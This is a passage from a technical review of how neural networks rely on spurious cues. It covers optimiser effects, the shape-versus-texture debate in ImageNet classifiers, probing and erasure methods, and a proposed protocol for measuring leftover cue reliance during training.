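The calculation also changes when the cue has exceptions. In the spiral task, a larger v_easy reduces the loss on every example, so the uphill step tends to lower v_easy. In the two-weight classifier at ρ = 0.95, the cue weight's gradients from examples that follow the cue and those that break it nearly cancel later in training, so the uphill step changes almost only the core weight. For example, at c = 3 and s = 1.57, a step of ε = 0.5 temporarily lowers the core weight to 2.5 but leaves the cue weight at 1.57.

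SAM then follows nearly the same path as ordinary training, but about e^ε times as fast. With ε = 0.5, relative reliance at t = 1,000 would be about 0.23 instead of 0.25, but the cue weight would still approach 1.47. Any larger effect of SAM on a learned cue would have to come from the hidden layers.

### Does noise favour simpler networks?

*Stochastic Collapse* (2023) describes an effect of gradient noise that could preserve an easy cue. Once a network reaches certain arrangements of weights, it stays in them for the rest of training. For example, two identical neurons receive identical updates and so remain identical, while a neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero receives no updates. The paper finds that gradient noise attracts networks towards these arrangements, which leaves them with fewer independent neurons. More noise strengthens the attraction, sometimes even towards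 points that do not minimise the training loss.

In the XOR task, the network needs two kinds of neuron for the cue but four for the core feature. If noise removed neurons until only a simple solution remained, the network might keep the cue and lose the core feature. This is an inference from the theory, since *Stochastic Collapse* discusses simpler networks in general, not spurious cues.

A network that relies on the cue may need many neurons to memorise the minority examples. If noise removes those neurons first, the network misclassifies those examples again, and their gradients favour the core feature. A preference for simpler networks can either increase or reduce reliance on the cue, depending on whether memorising the minority examples takes more neurons than computing the core feature.

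In experiments by Barsbey and colleagues, high learning rates produced networks that were more accurate without the cue and easier to compress, which favours the second possibility. Accuracy without the cue improved even at learning rates too low to increase the number of inactive neurons, so the inactive neurons probably didn't cause the improvement.

### Changing the learning rate after the core feature is learned

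To test whether an optimiser removes a network's reliance on a spurious cue or instead influences which features it selects early in training, researchers would need to change the optimiser only after the network has learned the core feature. The fine-tuning experiments by Lubana and colleagues came close, but they also changed the training data.

The parity task would allow a cleaner test because it provides unlimited new examples and the cue bits are known. One could train a network with a low learning rate at ρ = 0.9 until it fully learned the core feature, then make several copies. One copy would continue training with the same settings, while the others would each switch to a higher learning rate, smaller batches or SAM. The switch would have to come soon after the network learned the core feature, before the loss saturated.

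At regular intervals, one would change only the cue bits and measure the cue's contribution to the output, then do the same for the core feature. One would need to compare the copies when their core contributions were equal, because a higher learning rate also speeds up training, and relative reliance on the cue could fall just because the core contribution had grown. Under the two-subnetwork calculation for this task, the cue's contribution should settle near 1.10 at ρ = 0.9. If it stayed well below that value in the high-rate copy but not in the unchanged one, the high rate would have removed part of a learned cue.

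A sudden increase in the learning rate could also destroy the core feature and make the network relearn both features. To rule this out, the core contribution would have to stay high throughout the switch. Other runs would use the high rate only at the start of training and lower it before the network learned the core feature. If those runs had the same low reliance on the cue, and late increases had no effect, the benefit would come from what the network learns early in training.

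## Shape and texture in ImageNet classifiers: two tests that can disagree

In a parity task, researchers can measure reliance on the cue by changing a few bits. A photograph of an elephant has no separate bits for the animal's outline and its wrinkled skin, so researchers have to alter the image in other ways, and different alterations can lead to different conclusions. The best-known disagreement of this kind is about whether ImageNet-trained convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image, recognise objects mainly by shape or by texture.

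Neither shape nor texture is strictly a spurious cue. An elephant's skin is as much a part of the animal as its outline, and ImageNet was not built so that either property would match the label at a known rate. But the same tests apply to clearer cases, such as a bird and its background.

### Cue-conflict images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Their test has four steps.

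1. Collect 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 classes such as cat, car and bottle. Keep only pictures that all four networks in the test classify correctly.
2. Use style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 combined images.
3. Show these to people and networks, and record which of the 16 classes they choose.
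4. Set aside the answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. The shape score is the share of the remaining answers that match the shape.

People had a shape score of 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, VGG-16 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%. These networks date from 2012 to 2015, so their scores may not apply to current image networks.

Geirhos and colleagues had first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which CNNs recognised much less well than people did. The CNNs may have done worse because they had not been trained on such images, so the researchers switched to conflict images, which look more like photographs.

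A network can do fairly well on ImageNet without learning outlines. One that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images. Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every image had the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its shape score rose to 81%. The network started from ordinary ImageNet weights, so it had probably learned to use texture and then largely stopped following it. As with the balanced sets of birds and faces, the change came from new data rather than longer training on the old data.

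### Weakening one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a forced choice between two cues does not measure how much a network needs either of them. A cue can win because it is more conspicuous, even if the network would do almost as well without it. They also object to the way Geirhos and colleagues ran the test:

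- The texture pictures contain colour and pieces of shape, such as parts of outlines.
- Style transfer also fills the background with texture, which gives the network more evidence for the texture class than for the shape class.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

They instead weakened one feature in an ordinary photograph and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 classes. To weaken shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid disrupts the overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the local shape of an object's parts. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. They removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written class names.

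The table gives each model's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy on the original photographs. ConvNeXtV2 is a more recent CNN, and CLIP is a transformer that learned to match images with captions.

| Network | Overall shape (3 × 3) | Local shape (6 × 6) | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
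| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept most of its accuracy when texture was weak but lost most of it on the 6 × 6 grid. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can reduce this reliance. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

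The choice of photographs probably makes texture look less important than it is, because a ResNet-50 had classified most of the 800 with high confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell on average to 62% of its original level when texture was weakened and to 24% when pieces of the image were shuffled. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of classes, but the 38% loss from weakening texture indicates substantial reliance on it.

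### What counts as texture

The papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues claim that texture matters more than *global* shape, and the table is consistent with this for the basic ResNet-50, which lost slightly more accuracy from the texture filter than from the 3 × 3 grid.

The dispute is mostly about local shape. The 6 × 6 grid cuts a photograph 224 pixels wide into pieces about 37 pixels wide, so it breaks up small parts such as an eye or a wheel. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region with the same statistics throughout, which can include small shapes. Their test counts a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has an outline. The same local detail can therefore count as texture in one paper and as shape in the other. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the cue-conflict results may have reflected reliance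 on local shape.

### Replies to the objections

Geirhos and colleagues had already run two control experiments that bear on the objections. In one, they told people to ignore shape and choose the texture, but people still showed a substantial shape bias. The icons are therefore less likely to have caused the original result, although they were still on the screen. In the other, they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. This weakened the CNNs' texture bias, so texture in the background may explain part of the original result.

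Suppression also has a problem, because a shuffled photograph is as unfamiliar to a network as a silhouette. Burgert and colleagues checked this by copying only the seams of a shuffled image onto the intact photograph. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 7% after shuffling. The seams were enough to cause about half of the loss, although they also interrupt some real outlines. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% with the seams and 35% after shuffling. The networks' results may differ partly because some networks handle unfamiliar images better, especially since modern training often covers or replaces blocks of an image.

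The suppression methods also differ in strength, so both tests can be right about the same network even when they disagree. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape, while the 6 × 6 grid left all of the texture and 18% of the shape. Suppose texture contributes 1.8 to a network's score and shape contributes 1.5, and each contribution shrinks in proportion to these measures. The network then follows texture on a conflict image. On an ordinary photograph, the filter lowers the total from 3.3 to 2.13 and the grid lowers it to 2.06, so shape seems to matter more.

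Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two kinds of suppression on a common scale. They described each image by a fixed set of handcrafted features and calculated J, the spread between classes divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

1 − J(altered images) / J(original images).

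They weakened texture by blurring the image and shape by smoothly bending it. When both changes did equal damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending, which reverses Burgert and colleagues' ranking.

This is good evidence that the ranking depends on how strongly each feature is suppressed, but it does not show which feature matters more. Blurring also damages outlines, and it left only 57% of the original value on one of the paper's two shape measures. Smooth bending probably leaves small parts more intact than shuffling does, so it is a weaker test of local shape. The scale depends on handcrafted features, which may miss information that a CNN uses.

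Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found problems with both tests. When they asked people to name the shape and the texture in the original conflict images, people got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. Many images may therefore have given people no real choice between shape and texture.

The result also depends on how answers are scored. When CNNs could choose any ImageNet label, their answers matched the shape in 4% of conflict images and the texture in 21%. When Kim and colleagues restricted the labels to the test's own classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. Of the answers that matched either shape or texture, 16% matched the shape by the first method and 40% by the second.

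The shape score is a ratio, so it also doesn't measure how well a network uses either feature. A network that chooses the shape's class on 8% of images and the texture's class on 2% gets the same score as one that does so on 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues stored networks' weights with fewer and fewer bits, which made the networks less accurate. Their cue-conflict scores shifted toward shape, but separate tests showed that the networks were getting worse at using both features. A rising shape score during training could mislead in the same way.

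Kim and colleagues instead use images that contain only outlines or only texture, and record how highly the network ranks the correct label. By this measure, texture's share for a standard ResNet-50 was 0.49, compared with 0.77 in the cue-conflict test. They also report that Burgert and colleagues' method failed to detect the expected shift towards shape in networks whose training encouraged it. However, white outlines on a black background are unfamiliar to the network too. Success with an isolated feature shows that the network can use that feature, but not how much the feature contributes to the score on an ordinary photograph.

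### What tests based on decisions miss

In the two-weight classifier, we know exactly how much each feature contributes. At ρ = 0.95 and t = 1,000, the long-training formulas give a core weight of 6.08 and a cue weight of 1.47. The table shows the score for the correct label on different test inputs.

| Test input | Core's contribution | Cue's contribution | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
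| Cue agrees with the core | 6.08 | 1.47 | 7.55 | Correct |
| Cue conflicts with the core | 6.08 | −1.47 | 4.61 | Correct |
| Cue removed | 6.08 | 0 | 6.08 | Correct |
| Core at 20% strength, cue conflicts | 1.22 | −1.47 | −0.25 | Wrong |

When the cue and the core feature conflict, the model always follows the core feature, so a cue-conflict test shows no reliance on the cue. Removing the cue still changes the score by 1.47, but accuracy stays at 100%, so a suppression test that only counts correct answers doesn't detect the reliance either.

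Removing the core feature is just as misleading. If the cue matches the label in 95% of the test examples, the classifier keeps 95% accuracy by following the cue. Removing either feature alone lowers accuracy by at most five points, and accuracy falls to chance only when both are removed. Someone who tested one feature at a time might therefore conclude that the classifier hardly relied on either.

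For this reason, it helps to suppress features together as well as separately, as Burgert and colleagues did with pretrained networks on ordinary photographs. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and close to chance with only colour.

Gradually weakening the core feature is even more informative. When the cue and the core feature conflict, the cue determines the prediction once the core feature's contribution falls below 1.47/6.08, or about 24%, of its normal strength. This crossover point equals the relative reliance. It also shows when the remaining reliance on the cue could cause mistakes in practice, such as when fog or branches hide most of a bird.

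### Probing and erasing inside the network

Researchers can also look for a feature in the network's activations. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* treats 10,000 directions in the second-to-last layer of an ImageNet network as features. Simple features dominated early in training and complex ones emerged gradually, but the complex ones tended to have less effect on the network's decisions.

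A probe, or a refitted final layer, shows only that a feature is decodable. To find out whether the network uses it, we can erase the feature from the activations and run the rest of the network as usual. Amnesic probing does this in five steps.

1. Record the activations at one layer for many examples, along with the value of the cue in each.
2. Train a linear probe to predict the cue. Its weights define a direction in the space of activations.
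3. Subtract from every activation vector its component along that direction.
4. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance.
5. Pass the altered activations through the rest of the original network and measure how much the output changes.

The control is to remove the same number of random directions. If that changes the output just as much, the effect of the original removal may have little to do with the cue.

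Erasing directions can give a very clear result when researchers already know which ones to remove, as Nanda and colleagues did for the modular-addition algorithm.

Finding the directions with probes is riskier, because the method can remove the core feature along with a correlated cue. Suppose we treat the two inputs of the two-weight classifier as activations and try to erase the cue using data with ρ = 0.95. In the best case, the first probe finds exactly the cue input, and removing it changes the score by 1.47, which is the correct amount. But the core input still predicts the cue correctly 95% of the time, so the second probe finds the core input, and that gets removed too. The score drops to zero, so the classifier appears to have relied entirely on the cue.

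A gentler method subtracts only the part of each activation that the cue predicts linearly. The core input y and the cue z have a correlation of 2ρ − 1, or 0.9, so the erasure replaces y with y − 0.9z and z with 0. On a majority example, this lowers the score from 7.55 to 6.08 × 0.1, or 0.61. The drop of 6.94 is almost five times the cue's real contribution. Removing random directions would not reveal this error, because in a large network they would rarely contain much of the core feature.

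Finding the directions on balanced data, where the cue and the core feature are uncorrelated, fixes this. The gentler method then removes only the cue input and gives the correct change of 1.47. In a deep network, later layers may still recover the cue from nonlinear traces that a linear probe cannot detect, which would make reliance look too small. The altered activations may also be unlike any that the later layers received in training, which could make reliance look too large.

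### Measuring leftover reliance during training

The most direct protocol combines matched images with scores. For a bird classifier, it could work as follows.

1. Take held-out photographs and make four versions of each scene, with a waterbird or a landbird against water or land. Also make a control version that swaps one water background for another.
2. Record the score, not just the decision. With two labels, the background's contribution *b* is half the change in score when only the background type changes, and the bird's contribution *a* is half the change when only the bird type changes. In the two-weight classifier, changing the cue moves the score from 7.55 to 4.61, and half of that change is 1.47. With more than two labels, use the score for the bird's class minus the score for the class that the background suggests.
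3. Report *b* and *b/a* separately, along with their spread across photographs, since an average near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions.
4. On conflicting images, fade the bird in steps and find the strength at which half the decisions follow the background. If the two contributions simply add up and the bird's contribution shrinks in proportion to its strength, this point should be close to *b/a*. A large difference suggests that the features interact or that the fading does not work as intended.
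5. Erase the background from the activations, using directions found on balanced data, and compare the change in score with *b*.

Checkpoints should be spaced by ratio, for example at every doubling of training time. In the two-weight classifier, relative reliance falls by only about 2% of its value between t = 900 and t = 1,000, so it would look like it had plateaued if checkpoints near the end of a run were evenly spaced. Measurements should start before training, because a pretrained network may already respond to the background. They should include the peak of *b* and the point where accuracy on new minority examples levels off. Training should then continue for several more doublings.

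*On the dynamic evolution of CLIP texture-shape bias* (2025) found a strong texture bias at the start of training that decreased over time. A single measurement would have missed this change, so early checkpoints matter. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) followed four layers of a ResNet-18 and found a clear transition only in the deepest of them, the 17th, so measurements inside the network should include the last few layers.

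The results also need baselines, because *b* may be above zero for reasons unrelated to the training correlation.

| Baseline | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Swapping one water background for another | Effects of editing the image |
| The same network trained with ρ = 0.5 | Responses to the background from pretraining or unfamiliar scenes |
| The best possible classifier for the data | Use of the background that is justified because the core feature is noisy |
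| *b* = ½ · ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)), or 1.47 at ρ = 0.95 | Mistaking the normal fall in *b* as the core feature grows for removal of the cue |

Hermann and colleagues use the third baseline, which is *b* = 0 if the bird always determines the label. The fourth is a reference value, not a strict prediction for a deep network, because memorisation, weight decay and pretraining can all change the result.

Each setting needs several runs from different random starting weights, and the ρ = 0.5 network needs the same number. The evidence for replacement is good if *b* falls to the level of the balanced networks while *a* stays high. *b* should also stay at that level at later checkpoints, because some of the small transformers that Chou and Hoang trained stopped following the cue and later returned to it.
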